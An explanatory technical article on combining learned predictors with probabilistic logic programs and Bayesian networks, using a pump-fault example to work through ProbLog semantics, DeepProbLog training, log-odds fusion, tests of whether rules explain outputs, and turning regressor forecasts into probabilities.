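# Combining learned predictors with probabilistic logic and Bayesian networks to explain and correct their outputs

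## What predictors, probabilistic logic and Bayesian networks are

A predictor is a model learned from data that maps an input to a class, a score or a number. Neural networks and large collections of decision trees are familiar examples. They are often accurate, but it is usually hard to see why they give the outputs they do. Probabilistic logic programs and Bayesian networks are models that a person can write down and in which every part has a stated meaning. Researchers combine them with predictors to explain the predictors' outputs and help correct the wrong ones. A predictor joined to such a program or network is called a hybrid. Much of this work is called neurosymbolic AI. *From statistical relational to neurosymbolic artificial intelligence* (Marra, Dumančić and colleagues, 2024) surveys that field alongside statistical relational AI, a neighbouring field that combines logic with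 probability.

### What a predictor puts out

A neural network passes its input through layers of weighted sums, each followed by a simple nonlinear function, and outputs one number or a short list of numbers. A classifier that sorts photographs of machinery into "leaking", "dry" and "unclear" might return 0.81, 0.12 and 0.07. A predictor whose output is a number, such as a temperature, is a regressor. A regression tree runs the input through a series of threshold tests, such as whether the current is above 12 amperes or the load is above 80 per cent, and returns the number stored at the leaf where the tests end.

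An ensemble combines the outputs of several predictors into one. A random forest averages the outputs of its trees, while a boosted ensemble adds them, because training fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones.

None of these outputs comes with an explanation. If three trees return 4, 5 and 9, the ensemble outputs their average, 6, just as it would if all three had returned 6. The average doesn't show how much the trees disagreed or which threshold tests produced their results. Anyone with access to the model can print those tests, and a single small tree is readable. But 500 trees of depth six can apply up to 3,000 comparisons to an input, a list too long for an engineer to use as an explanation of why a machine needs attention. Neural networks are even harder to interpret because their intermediate numbers need not correspond to any named concept. In both cases the calculations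 can be inspected, but they don't explain the output in words an engineer would use, such as "hot" and "worn".

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a directed graph without cycles whose nodes are random variables. An arrow from one variable to another makes the first a parent of the second. Each variable has a probability distribution given its parents, and for variables with a handful of values this is a table with one row for each combination of parent values, as Acclavio and Maieli (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Logic Programming with an Application to Bayesian Network Computations*, set out. Multiplying the matching entries gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

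$$P(x_1,\ldots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid \mathrm{parents}(x_i))$$

*How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* (Rückschloß and Weitkämper, 2026) gives an example in which clouds cause rain and rain wets the road. The sky is cloudy with probability 0.5. Rain has probability 0.6 if it is cloudy and 0 otherwise, and the road is wet with probability 0.9 if it rains and 0.1 if it doesn't. The network's factorisation gives the probability of cloud, rain and a wet road together as the product 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.27.

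With three variables, the factorisation saves little, needing five numbers instead of seven. With twenty yes-or-no variables, an unrestricted distribution needs 1,048,575 numbers, while a network with at most three arrows into any node needs at most 160. The saving depends on the assumption that each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents (artint.info textbook, *Belief Networks*). For example, once you know whether it rained, knowing about the clouds doesn't help you predict the state of the road. If that is false, say because low cloud also brings drizzle too light to count as rain, the graph is wrong and better numbers in the tables won't fix it.

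A user gives such a model a query, which is the statement whose probability they want, and evidence, which is whatever they take as observed. The answer is the probability of the query and evidence together, divided by the probability of the evidence. In the road example, the probability of rain is 0.3 before anything is observed. The road is wet with probability 0.34, and rain and a wet road occur together with probability 0.27, so seeing a wet road raises the probability of rain to 0.27 / 0.34, or about 0.79. The arrow runs from rain to road, but the model can also be used to infer rain from the state of the road.

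### Probabilistic logic programs

A logic program consists of facts and if-then rules. A probabilistic logic program attaches probabilities to some of the facts. The example that will recur throughout is a pump that may have a fault:

```
0.067 :: hot.
0.30  :: vibrating.
0.50  :: worn.

fault :- hot.
fault :- vibrating, worn.
```

`:-` means "if" and the comma means "and". The pump has a fault if it is hot, or if it is vibrating and worn. The 0.067 comes from a regressor that forecasts the pump's temperature, and the other two numbers are assumed. The notation is from ProbLog, a probabilistic extension of the programming language Prolog that De Raedt, Kimmig and Toivonen introduced in *ProbLog* in 2007.

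A line such as `0.30 :: vibrating` is a probabilistic fact, a basic statement that is true with the stated probability, independently of the other basic statements. The distribution semantics defines how to compute the probabilities of answers from such facts. It goes back to Poole (1993), in *Probabilistic Horn abduction and Bayesian networks*, and Sato (1995), in *A Statistical Learning Method for Logic Programs with Distribution Semantics*. Fierens, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2013), in *Inference and Learning in Probabilistic Logic Programs using Weighted Boolean Formulas*, give the procedure for ProbLog. A selection keeps each probabilistic fact with its probability p or drops it with probability 1 − p, and the probability of the whole selection is the product of these numbers. Each selection determines a possible world, in which the kept facts and everything that follows from them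 under the rules are true, and everything else is false. The world has the same probability as the selection. The probability of a query is the sum of the probabilities of the worlds in which it is true.

Three facts give eight worlds for the pump:

| hot | vibrating | worn | fault | probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes | 0.01005 |
| yes | yes | no | yes | 0.01005 |
| yes | no | yes | yes | 0.02345 |
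| yes | no | no | yes | 0.02345 |
| no | yes | yes | yes | 0.13995 |
| no | yes | no | no | 0.13995 |
| no | no | yes | no | 0.32655 |
| no | no | no | no | 0.32655 |

The five worlds with a fault add up to 0.20695, or 0.207. There is a shortcut. Vibration and wear occur together with probability 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15, and the pump escapes a fault only if it is not hot and this pair does not occur either:

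$$P(\text{fault})=1-(1-0.067)(1-0.15)=0.207$$

De Raedt and colleagues also describe the number as the chance that the query succeeds in a randomly drawn program, where each uncertain part is kept with its own probability. In a thousand draws, the fault would follow from about 207 of the programs.

A proof is a set of facts that, with the rules, is enough to derive the query. The fault has two proofs, {hot} and {vibrating, worn}. Adding their probabilities gives 0.067 + 0.15 = 0.217, which is too high because the sum counts twice the world in which the pump is hot, vibrating and worn. Poole kept simple addition valid by requiring that no two rules for the same statement apply at once. ProbLog drops that requirement, which makes rules easier to write, but answers take more computation. Listing all the worlds instead quickly becomes impractical, because their number doubles with every added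 fact.

Two assumptions in this semantics deserve suspicion when building a hybrid, and one is that the facts are independent. ProbLog's facts are independent by definition, but Sato allowed any joint distribution over them. In his toy example, two facts have probabilities 0.4 and 0.5, and both are true with probability 0.1, where independence would make it 0.2. A conclusion that follows from either fact then has probability 0.8, but assuming independence would give 0.7. Real pumps may well run hot and vibrate together, since a bad bearing can produce both. Poole's remedy is to add a further hypothesis, here "bad bearing", and let rules derive heat and vibration from it, though somebody still has to supply its probability. He argues that this is better than building dependence into the language, and he shows that independent hypotheses plus rules can represent anything that a Bayesian network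 over discrete variables can.

The other assumption, which first-order logic does not make, is that whatever the rules do not derive is false. Fierens and colleagues point out that "a if b" allows three combinations of truth values for a and b in first-order logic, but as a program with no other rules or facts it allows only the one in which both are false. In the pump example, a cracked casing therefore does not count as a fault if the machine stays cool and steady. Poole suggests adding a hypothesis of the form "true for some other reason" when the rules do not cover every case.

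### One rule for every pump

So far the program describes a single pump. First-order probabilistic logic adds variables, objects and relations, so that one statement can speak about a whole plant:

```
0.50 :: worn(X) :- pump(X).

fault(X) :- hot(X).
fault(X) :- vibrating(X), worn(X).
```

X stands for any pump, and grounding replaces X with each pump in turn. In a plant with 40 pumps, the two fault rules become 80 ground rules, and the line about wear becomes 40 independent probabilistic facts, each with probability 0.50. Adding a forty-first pump requires one more line, `pump(p41)`, plus any readings that describe it. In a Bayesian network drawn by hand, adding that pump would require four new nodes with their tables.

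Sharing the number 0.50 across all 40 facts also means that records from any pump help to estimate it. Marra and colleagues credit this sharing with more efficient learning and better generalisation. But it assumes that the pumps are alike in this respect, so a plant with two makes of pump may need a separate line for each.

The probability of heat should differ from pump to pump, and a predictor can supply it. A neural predicate is a probabilistic fact whose probability comes from a neural network, which computes it for each input. *Semirings for Probabilistic and Neuro-Symbolic Logic Programming* (Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a network receives a temperature of 18 °C and a pressure of 998 hPa and returns the probability that the day is cloudy. Ordinary rules, which stay the same for every input, are then used to compute the probabilities of rain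 and wet ground.

Relations between objects matter as much as the objects. Poole's leading example is a chain of three inverters, electronic gates that turn "on" into "off" and "off" into "on". One rule passes the value at a gate's output to the input of whatever gate it connects to, and two short facts describe the wiring. Rewiring the circuit changes only those facts. A plant engineer could similarly write one rule saying that a pump runs dry if the pump feeding it has a fault, instead of a separate rule for every pair of pumps.

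### From program to network and back

The pump program is also a Bayesian network:

```
hot ---------+
             |
vibrating ---+---> fault
             |
worn --------+
```

Its factorisation is

$$P(h,v,w,f)=P(h)\,P(v)\,P(w)\,P(f\mid h,v,w)$$

with the initials standing for the four variables. The three facts are nodes without parents. The table for the fault has eight rows, and since the rules leave nothing to chance every entry is 1 or 0: five ones and three zeros, in the pattern of the fault column above. Summing over the eight rows gives 0.207 again.

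The same construction works in general. The graph of a ground program, which is a program with no variables, has a node for each statement and an arrow from every condition of a rule to the rule's conclusion. If the graph has no cycle, the program defines a Bayesian network on it, because each selection of facts then gives every derived statement exactly one truth value. *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs* (2026) notes that an acyclic graph is sufficient for this.

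Rules can have their own probabilities. *From probability to causality in probabilistic logic programming* (Wurm, Rückschloß and Weitkämper, 2026) fills the tables for such rules using a formula called noisy-or. If the rules that apply have probabilities s₁, s₂ and so on, the conclusion is true with probability 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)… Suppose heat produced a fault only 80 per cent of the time, and vibration with wear 60 per cent. A pump with all three symptoms would have a fault with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.92. The paper's purpose is to recover causal directions from data. Its formal definition excludes rules that always hold, like the pump's, because they interfere with this. The exclusion does not affect the translation of the pump.

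ProbLog programs can contain cycles, which Bayesian networks do not allow. For example, a program can include the rule that a person smokes if someone who influences them smokes, even when two friends influence each other. The program still has a well-defined distribution, but the graph of its rules is not a Bayesian network.

Going from network to program takes one rule and one new probabilistic fact for each row of each table, a recipe that Marra and colleagues spell out. The wet road becomes:

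```
0.9 :: splash.
0.1 :: spill.

wet :- rain, splash.
wet :- \+ rain, spill.
```

Here `\+` means "not". The names of the new facts are arbitrary, though well-chosen names make the program easier to read. Acclavio and Maieli object that nodes with several parents and several children are awkward to express in rules that have a single conclusion each, and they propose a language whose rules may have many. Their objection is about how naturally the computation runs inside the logic, and nobody disputes that the distribution can be translated. Size is a more common problem. A node with ten yes-or-no parents has 1,024 rows, and a program with 1,024 rules is too long to read in practice. Translation is most useful when the rules are few and general, as they are for the pump.

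Markov logic and probabilistic soft logic are two related formalisms that appear often in the literature. Markov logic attaches a weight to each first-order formula, and a world is more probable the greater the total weight of the formula instances that are true in it. Rückschloß and Weitkämper remark that these weights have no intuitive interpretation. Probabilistic soft logic also uses weighted rules but lets a statement be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1, which makes the most probable state easier to approximate.

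### What "explain" can mean

Suppose a hybrid gives pump 7 a high fault probability and the operator asks why. One possible answer is the derivation, in which the rules infer a fault because the pump is vibrating and worn. Poole uses the word "explanation" in this sense, for an argument whose premises are hypotheses with known probabilities. In his inverter chain, the input and the final output are both off, though three working inverters should turn the output on. This has eight explanations. In three of them a single gate has short-circuited, and each of these has probability 0.01354. In another, the third gate has blown, with probability 0.01. The eight have a total probability of 0.05996. The same list gives a probability of 0.76 that the middle gate is sound, and an engineer can check every step by hand.

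However, a derivation only goes back as far as its facts. A proof that rests on `hot` doesn't explain why the regressor's forecast made heat likely, and it can be valid even when the forecast relies on a broken sensor. To understand the forecast, the operator needs an account of the predictor's own computation that shows which readings moved the forecast and through which trees or weights.

The operator may also be asking about the cause in the world, such as whether heat damages the pump or a damaged pump heats up. Probabilities alone often can't settle this. Wurm and colleagues give the example of patients on a drug who tend to have high blood pressure: the drug may raise it, high blood pressure may be why they take the drug, or some illness may cause both. In the pump network, we can reverse the arrow between heat and fault, add arrows from vibration and from wear to heat, and refill the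 tables so that every combination of values has the same probability as before. But the two networks predict different effects from a cooling system that makes overheating impossible. It would lower the fault probability from 0.207 to 0.15 if heat causes faults, but leave it at 0.207 if faults cause heat.

Rückschloß and Weitkämper illustrate the same distinction between observing and intervening with smokers, who are more likely to carry matches: finding matches on someone is a sign of smoking, but handing out matches doesn't make anyone smoke. They show that a large class of ProbLog programs, those with no cycle through a negation, has a sound causal reading in which each rule states that its conditions cause its conclusion. This result justifies causal answers when the program's author wrote the rules in causal order, but it doesn't establish whether the author did so. There is also no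 guarantee that the rules of a program learned from data are in causal order.

### What "correct" can mean

A technician finds that pump 7 is scorching hot, although the regressor's forecast gave heat a probability of only 0.067. One response is to flag the output, which means marking it as doubtful and passing the case to a person without changing the number. Another is to change the output for this case only. Setting `hot` to true makes the first rule apply, which raises the fault probability to 1. The regressor itself is unchanged, so the same readings will produce 0.067 again tomorrow. A third response is to retrain the regressor, which alters its parameters and therefore its future forecasts, including those for other pumps.

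Logical rules can serve either of the last two purposes, and it is easy to misread which one a published result concerns. *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (Dickens, Pryor and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes systems that use rules as a penalty during training from systems that enforce them when making a prediction. Training with a penalty stores the knowledge in the network's weights. The system doesn't reason with the rules at prediction time, so any particular output may still break them. Marra and colleagues add that storing knowledge this way reduces control and interpretability, although such systems often scale much better. When the rules stay in the model, an engineer can edit them without retraining anything.

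Higher accuracy from a training penalty is therefore no evidence that an operator could read or overrule a single forecast. Each kind of correction also needs its own test. Flags should be judged by how many flagged outputs were wrong and how many wrong outputs were not flagged. A method that changes outputs should correct more forecasts than it makes wrong. A retrained predictor should be tested on pumps that were not in its training data.

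## Choosing how to join the predictor to the logic or network

The pump program gets the probability of heat from a regressor and uses rules for everything else. Three other ways to build a hybrid are also common. The choice determines what an operator can learn from the system and which mistakes people can correct.

### Four arrangements

A predictor can supply facts to a program, as the regressor does for the pump. The derivation then explains the step from 0.067 to 0.207 but not the 0.067 itself. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) notes this limit for neurosymbolic models in general.

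A predictor can instead be one conditional distribution inside a larger network, where some uncertain variables are its inputs and others depend on its output. The explanation then shows how evidence about one variable changes the probabilities of the others.

A surrogate is a separate, readable model fitted to imitate the predictor's outputs. It explains the predictor only to the extent that their outputs agree.

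Finally, rules can check the predictor's output. A rule might reject any forecast of a cool pump while a sensor on the casing reads 95 °C. Marra, Genevès and colleagues note that a layer that checks, repairs or rejects outputs can give a guarantee, which a training penalty cannot, but only relative to the rules as written and the readings the layer receives. The rules can also include error rules learned from the predictor's past mistakes.

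| Arrangement | What the explanation explains | Errors it can change | Needs the predictor's weights? | Suits tree ensembles? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor supplies facts | How the conclusion follows from the predicted concepts | Wrong conclusions, by editing rules or facts; wrong concepts in future cases, if training continues through the rules | Only for joint training | Yes, usually frozen |
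| Predictor is one distribution in a network | How evidence about some variables changes others | Any variable connected to the evidence, for the case at hand | Only for joint training | Yes, if it outputs a distribution |
| Surrogate beside the predictor | The surrogate's outputs, and the predictor's where the two agree | None directly | No | Yes |
| Rules check the output | Why the system accepted, flagged or changed an output | Outputs that break a rule | No | Yes |

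The table leaves out training penalties such as Semantic Loss, which *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) describes, because they don't produce a derivation that an operator can read.

### Supplying facts: DeepProbLog

DeepProbLog, which Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, introduced, is ProbLog with neural predicates. For a yes-or-no concept the declaration takes one line. In the notation of Derkinderen and colleagues, heat would be

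```
nn(m_hot, [X]) :: hot(X).
```

where `m_hot` names a network and X is the pump whose readings go into it. A network that chooses among several values needs a longer declaration, because exactly one of the values must hold. The standard example is a network that reads a handwritten digit:

```
nn(m_digit, I, [0,...,9]) :: digit(I,0); ... ; digit(I,9).

addition(X,Y,Z) :- digit(X,N1), digit(Y,N2), Z is N1+N2.
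```

The first statement turns the network's ten outputs for image I into the probabilities of ten mutually exclusive facts. These probabilities must add up to 1, so the network ends in a softmax layer, which rescales any list of scores to positive numbers that add up to 1. The second statement defines what it means for two images to add up to Z. The training data consist of pairs of images labelled only with their sum, not with the individual digits.

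Suppose the label is 1. The network gives the first image probability 0.8 of being a 0 and 0.1 of being a 1, and it gives the second image 0.3 and 0.6. Only two combinations produce the sum, 0 + 1 and 1 + 0. They exclude each other, so this time simple addition is valid:

$$P(\text{sum}=1)=0.8\times0.6+0.1\times0.3=0.51$$

Training should raise this number. The logic can work out how much it depends on each output of the network: raising the first image's probability of being a 0 by 0.01 adds 0.006 to the result, because the second image is a 1 with probability 0.6. From there the chain rule leads back to a weight θ inside the network:

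$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial P}\sum_i\frac{\partial P}{\partial p_i}\,\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial\theta}$$

L is the loss, here −ln P, and the pᵢ are the network's outputs. The program supplies the middle factor, and ordinary backpropagation supplies the last one. Manhaeve and colleagues describe the program and the network as black boxes to each other, since the program takes only the network's outputs and the network receives only the gradient with respect to those outputs. Both images pass through the same network, so their contributions to the gradient add.

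Given the label, a sum of 1, the digits are 0 + 1 with probability 0.48 / 0.51, or 0.94, and 1 + 0 with probability 0.06.

| Digit | Network's probability | Probability given the sum |
|---|---|---|
| First image is 0 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| First image is 1 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| First image is anything else | 0.10 | 0 |
| Second image is 0 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Second image is 1 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Second image is anything else | 0.10 | 0 |

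For this loss, the gradient at each score entering the softmax layer is the middle column minus the right-hand one. One step of training therefore moves the network's probabilities towards those in the right-hand column. The gradient is larger for the second image, about which the network was less sure. Seibt, De Raedt and Marra (2026), in *EM-NeSy*, base a training method on this fact. Their logic engine computes the right-hand column, and the network trains on it as if it were a set of labels. They prove that the gradients equal those of end-to-end training when the inference is exact. The engine doesn't have to be differentiable, so the method can also use approximate solvers.

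The same backward pass can learn the probabilities of plain facts. In an example from Manhaeve and colleagues, a player wins a game if a ball drawn from an urn is red or at least one of two coins shows heads. The network assigns the coins probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 of showing heads, and the player wins with probability 0.96. The gradient of the win probability is 0.4 for the first coin, 0.05 for the second and 0.08 for the share of red balls, so a lost game corrects the network's estimate for the first coin most.

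The 2018 experiment compared this DeepProbLog hybrid with a convolutional network, then the usual kind of image classifier, which had to pick one of the 19 possible sums directly. The hybrid learned faster and ended up more accurate. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019) reports that with 30,000 training pairs, the hybrid got 97.2 per cent of sums right and the plain network 93.5 per cent. With 300 pairs, they got 67.2 and 23.6 per cent, though the hybrid's result varied by about 25 points between runs. The hybrid had to learn only ten digits, while the plain network had to learn a hundred combinations of them. The hybrid's digit reader also worked on two-digit numbers without further training, with 93.4 per cent accuracy.

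The experiment matters historically because it showed that a network could learn concepts from labels on the conclusions alone. It is weaker evidence for using the method in a plant, because addition is a complete and certain rule, while "vibrating and worn means a fault" is an engineer's approximation, and an error in it would pass into the network through the same gradient. The experiment measured only accuracy, not whether anyone could use the derivations.

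In some later systems, the probabilities no longer describe how likely statements about the world are to be true. Summing over possible worlds takes a lot of computation, so *DeepProofLog* (Jiao, Castellano Ontiveros and colleagues, 2025) attaches probabilities to the steps of a proof instead, using a network to score each possible next step. A probability of 0.7 then describes how likely the prover is to take a particular step, and an engineer who reads it as the chance that a pump is worn will be misled.

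### Why tree ensembles usually stay frozen

The last factor in the chain rule is a problem for trees. A tree that tests whether the current is above 12 amperes has a stepped output. If the threshold moves to 12.01, almost every input stays at the same leaf and gets the same output, while any input that changes leaves jumps to a different output. The derivative with respect to the threshold is zero nearly everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so the gradient from the logic reaches the tree's output but can't show which way to move the threshold.

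Trees can still be trained through the logic in principle, because the numbers stored at their leaves have derivatives, and a boosted ensemble could fit its next tree to the gradient that the logic returns. But DeepProbLog passes its gradients to PyTorch, a library for training neural networks, so this would take extra engineering. Practitioners usually train the trees on labelled data, freeze them and have the program read their outputs. Freezing also has the advantage that a regressor trained on measured temperatures keeps forecasting temperatures, whatever the rules are.

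Without a gradient, the predictor can still be trained on corrected labels. In abductive learning, a reasoner replaces predictions that break the rules with consistent ones and retrains the predictor on the result. According to *Learning Part*, a page in the documentation of the abductive learning toolkit ABLkit, the predictor can be any model with the interface of the Python library scikit-learn. ABLkit's *Zoo* example uses a random forest to sort 101 animals into seven classes, with rules such as "an animal that gives milk is a mammal". After three rounds of revision and retraining, test accuracy rose from 0.903 to 0.968.

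Those figures match 28 and then 30 correct out of 31 test animals. The example shows that a forest can learn from revised labels, but it has no comparison with a forest retrained on its own unrevised predictions, so we can't tell how much the rules helped.

### A predictor inside a larger network

In DeepProbLog, the network always runs first and the logic second. Kikaj, Marra and colleagues (2025) object in *DEEPGRAPHLOG for Layered Neurosymbolic AI* that this order keeps a network from using uncertain facts from other parts of the program. In their system, a graph neural network, which takes objects and their relations as input, can supply the probability of one statement given the truth of others. In their example, block a rests on block b with probability 0.7 and is next to block c with probability 0.4. The network returns a probability that block a can move for each arrangement these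 two facts allow, and the system weights each answer by the probability of that arrangement. Relational Bayesian networks joined to graph neural networks work similarly.

Kikaj and colleagues also object that DeepProbLog treats its facts as independent, so its networks cannot learn dependencies between them. Marra, Genevès and colleagues answer a broader form of this objection by noting that rules can express dependence through shared causes. Both points hold, because an engineer who knows the shared cause, such as the bad bearing, can write it into the rules, but one who only suspects a connection needs a component that can learn it.

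For the pump, suppose a predictor replaces the fault rules. It takes vibration and wear as inputs and returns a fault probability of 0.05 with neither, 0.20 with wear alone, 0.30 with vibration alone and 0.90 with both. Vibration still has probability 0.30 and wear 0.50, so

$$P(\text{fault})=0.35\times0.05+0.35\times0.20+0.15\times0.30+0.15\times0.90=0.2675$$

When a technician confirms a fault, the probability of vibration rises from 0.30 to (0.045 + 0.135) / 0.2675, or 0.67, without any change to the predictor's parameters. Evidence about the output has updated the probability of an input, even though the predictor's workings are opaque. The calculation needs only the predictor's four outputs, so a random forest would serve as well as a neural network. However, the number of outputs needed doubles with every uncertain yes-or-no input, so ten such inputs would take 1,024 runs. Another drawback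 is that the program no longer contains a rule explaining why vibration and wear together are so much worse than either alone.

### Fusing a rule's probability with a predictor's

When the predictor and the rules both give a probability for the same statement, the system can combine the two, so that the rules raise or lower the output but cannot override it. *EduRiskX* (Fu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) does this to predict which students on an online course are at risk of failing or dropping out. A neural network computes one probability from each student's weekly activity. Separately, 120 rules mined from the training data check for patterns such as no forum visits in the first weeks. Each rule that applies adds between 0.1 and 0.3 to a rule score, which is capped at 1.

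The formula for combining them uses log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p, written logit(p), are ln(p / (1 − p)). They are zero when p is 0.5, positive when p is above 0.5 and negative when p is below it. The function σ turns log-odds back into a probability.

$$P_{\text{final}}=\sigma\big(\alpha\,\mathrm{logit}(P_{\text{net}})+\beta\,\mathrm{logit}(P_{\text{rule}})+b\big)$$

Fu and colleagues freeze the network and the rules and learn only α, β and b. The method therefore needs no access to the predictor's weights and would work equally well with a tree ensemble. They prefer this method to the probabilistic OR, P₁ + P₂ − P₁P₂, which treats the two sources as independent even though both concern the same student.

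Suppose a classifier trained on past breakdowns gives a pump a fault probability of 0.90, while the pump program gives 0.207. Their log-odds are 2.20 and −1.34. With α and β at 1 and b at 0, the sum is 0.85 and the fused probability is 0.70. If β is 0.1 instead, the fused probability is 0.89, so the rules have barely changed the classifier's estimate. The operator's screen would show the same derivation in both cases. To avoid misleading the operator, the display has to include β logit(P_rule), the amount by which the rules moved the log-odds.

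If no rule applies, the rule score is 0 and its log-odds are minus infinity, so with a positive β the formula returns 0 however high the network's probability is. A rule score of 1, which the pump program reaches as soon as someone observes heat, makes the formula return 1. A builder therefore has to keep the rule scores within a range such as 0.01 to 0.99, and that range determines the greatest influence the rules can have.

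In one comparison, the full system first detected at-risk students in week 9.32 on average, against week 10.56 for the network alone. By the end of the course their F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) were almost equal, at 0.894 and 0.891. The earlier detection may come partly from flagging more students. At week 5, the full system found 68 per cent of at-risk students, while a plain Transformer, a standard type of neural network, found 53 per cent. But based on the published F1 scores, only about 71 per cent of the full system's flags were correct, against about 79 per cent of the Transformer's. Differences in how the two networks were built and trained also contribute to that gap.

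The published cases don't demonstrate the learned formula. Fu and colleagues do not report α, β or b. For one student, the network gives 0.42, the rules give 0.45, and the fused result is 0.681, which they attribute to the formula. But two inputs below 0.5 must give an output below 0.5 if the weights are positive and there is no offset. The probabilistic OR, which they say they replaced, gives exactly 0.681. Two other cases use the OR explicitly, and in one of them 0.65 and 0.55 should give 0.8425, but the paper reports 0.8075.

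### Testing whether the rule still explains the output

The rules listed with a fused output may not explain the decision. The simplest test is to remove them and see whether the decision changes. In another EduRiskX case, the network gives 0.98 and eight rules apply, for a fused probability of 0.995. The system rates anything from 0.9 upwards as critical, so the student would have been rated critical without the rules, which only describe the student's behaviour. The rules did change the decision for the student at 0.42, because the network alone would have led to no action. Even then, a rule may reveal little about the individual. By the paper's own figures, the rule about low use of course content in the first weeks covers every student.

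The opposite test removes the predictor. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, study classifiers that predict from named concepts plus a "sidechannel" of numbers that people can't interpret. They run each model normally, then again with the sidechannel replaced by values that carry no information about the input. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of cases in which the two decisions agree. The test also applies to log-odds fusion, because one design they cover works in much the same way, adding an uninterpretable score to an interpretable model's score.

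For the pump with a fused probability of 0.70, we can test the classifier's effect by keeping the rules' 0.207 and replacing the classifier's 0.90 with its outputs on the training pumps. If three quarters of those outputs were 0.1 and the rest 0.9, the fused values would be 0.028 and 0.70, with a weighted average of 0.20. The alarm disappears, so the classifier was responsible for it and the rules cannot explain it.

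Debot and Marra found low scores in models trained only for accuracy, even on digit addition, where the concepts contain everything the task requires. Adding a penalty for disagreement between the two runs raised the scores. For one linear model on photographs of faces, the penalty shifted much of the weight from the sidechannel to named concepts, while accuracy fell from 84.94 to 84.75 per cent. However, some models with simple readable parts showed a trade-off between accuracy and independence on digit addition.

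Debot and Marra give the score a margin of error of two percentage points for 1,000 test cases, but the inequality they cite gives about 4.3 points at 95 per cent confidence. When few pumps are faulty, the two runs will agree on most of the healthy ones whatever the rules contribute, so it is better to compute the score separately for the cases that raise an alarm.

### Questions to ask, in order

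In *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026) propose comparing designs by how they reason, what they can assure, how they communicate with people and how they learn. For someone choosing among these arrangements, the practical questions are roughly these:

1. Does the user want a reason for the conclusion or an account of the predictor? If it is the predictor, start with a surrogate.
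2. Is there a requirement that no output may break? Put a check after the predictor. Fusion won't do, because a confident predictor can outvote the rules.
3. Does the predictor output concepts that an expert can write rules about? If so, let it supply facts. If it gives only the final answer, the options are a check or fusion, and fusion needs both of the removal tests.
4. Must later findings revise the variables that feed the predictor? Then it belongs inside a larger network.
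5. Should the rules also retrain the predictor? Gradients require a neural network and access to its weights. With trees, plan on revised labels or leave them frozen.

For the pump, these answers suggest using a frozen regressor to supply facts to the logic program, since engineers want explanations in terms of heat, vibration and wear. But the program needs the probability that the pump is hot, and the regressor only forecasts its temperature in degrees.

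## Turning a predictor's output into probabilities

Suppose the regressor forecasts 84 °C for pump 7, its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 °C, and engineers call a pump hot above 90 °C. The threshold is 1.5 standard deviations above the forecast, so

$$P(T>90)=1-\Phi\left(\frac{90-84}{4}\right)=1-\Phi(1.5)=0.067$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. This is the 0.067 in the pump program. With a standard deviation of 6 °C, the same forecast would give 0.16, and the fault probability would rise from 0.207 to 0.28. The program computes an answer from any number between 0 and 1, so a mistake at this step produces no error message.

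### Where the distribution comes from

Many regressors return only a point forecast, here 84 °C. If the program compares that forecast with 90 °C, a forecast of 89.9 °C makes `hot` false and gives a fault probability of 0.15, while a forecast of 90.1 °C gives 1. The simplest fix is to test the regressor on pumps that were not in its training data and count how often the real temperature was more than 6 °C above the forecast. This works with any frozen ensemble and doesn't require normally distributed errors, but it assumes that errors for pump 7 are like those for the other pumps.

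The spread of the trees' predictions in a random forest tends to understate the error of the forecast. It mostly reflects uncertainty about the average temperature of pumps with these readings, and individual pumps vary around that average. If the predictions of 500 trees have a standard deviation of 1 °C, treating that as the forecast's error puts 90 °C six standard deviations away and gives it a probability of about one in a billion, which is likely far too low. In a boosted ensemble, the spread is even less useful as an error estimate, because the later trees return corrections instead of temperatures.

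Some regressors output quantiles, which are temperatures that the reading should stay below with stated probabilities. If the 90 per cent quantile for pump 7 is 89.1 °C and the 95 per cent quantile is 90.6 °C, the probability of exceeding 90 °C is between 0.05 and 0.10, and linear interpolation gives 0.07. Quantiles can represent lopsided errors and errors that are larger for some pumps than others. However, they lose detail between the chosen levels and beyond the last one. If the regressor stopped at the 90 per cent quantile, we would know only that the probability of exceeding 90 °C is below 0.10.

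Binning replaces the regressor with a classifier over ranges such as "below 80", "80 to 90" and "above 90". Its outputs can go straight into the program, but if an engineer moves the limit to 88 °C, they don't give the probability of exceeding it. The classifier also treats 90.1 °C and 120 °C alike, and it has little data on the top range if few pumps have reached it.

### Comparisons inside the program: DeepSeaProbLog

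All these methods give the program a probability and discard the temperature, which causes inconsistencies when several rules depend on the temperature. Suppose a second rule stops any pump above 95 °C, and pump 7 has probability 0.003 of being that hot. If the program stores "above 90" and "above 95" as independent probabilistic facts, both are true with probability only 0.0002. So in most of the worlds where the pump is above 95 °C, it is not above 90 °C.

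DeepSeaProbLog, which De Smet, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in Discrete-Continuous Domains*, introduced, extends DeepProbLog to keep the temperature as a random variable:

```
temp(X) ~ normal(temp_net(X)).

hot(X)  :- temp(X) > 90.
stop(X) :- temp(X) > 95.
```

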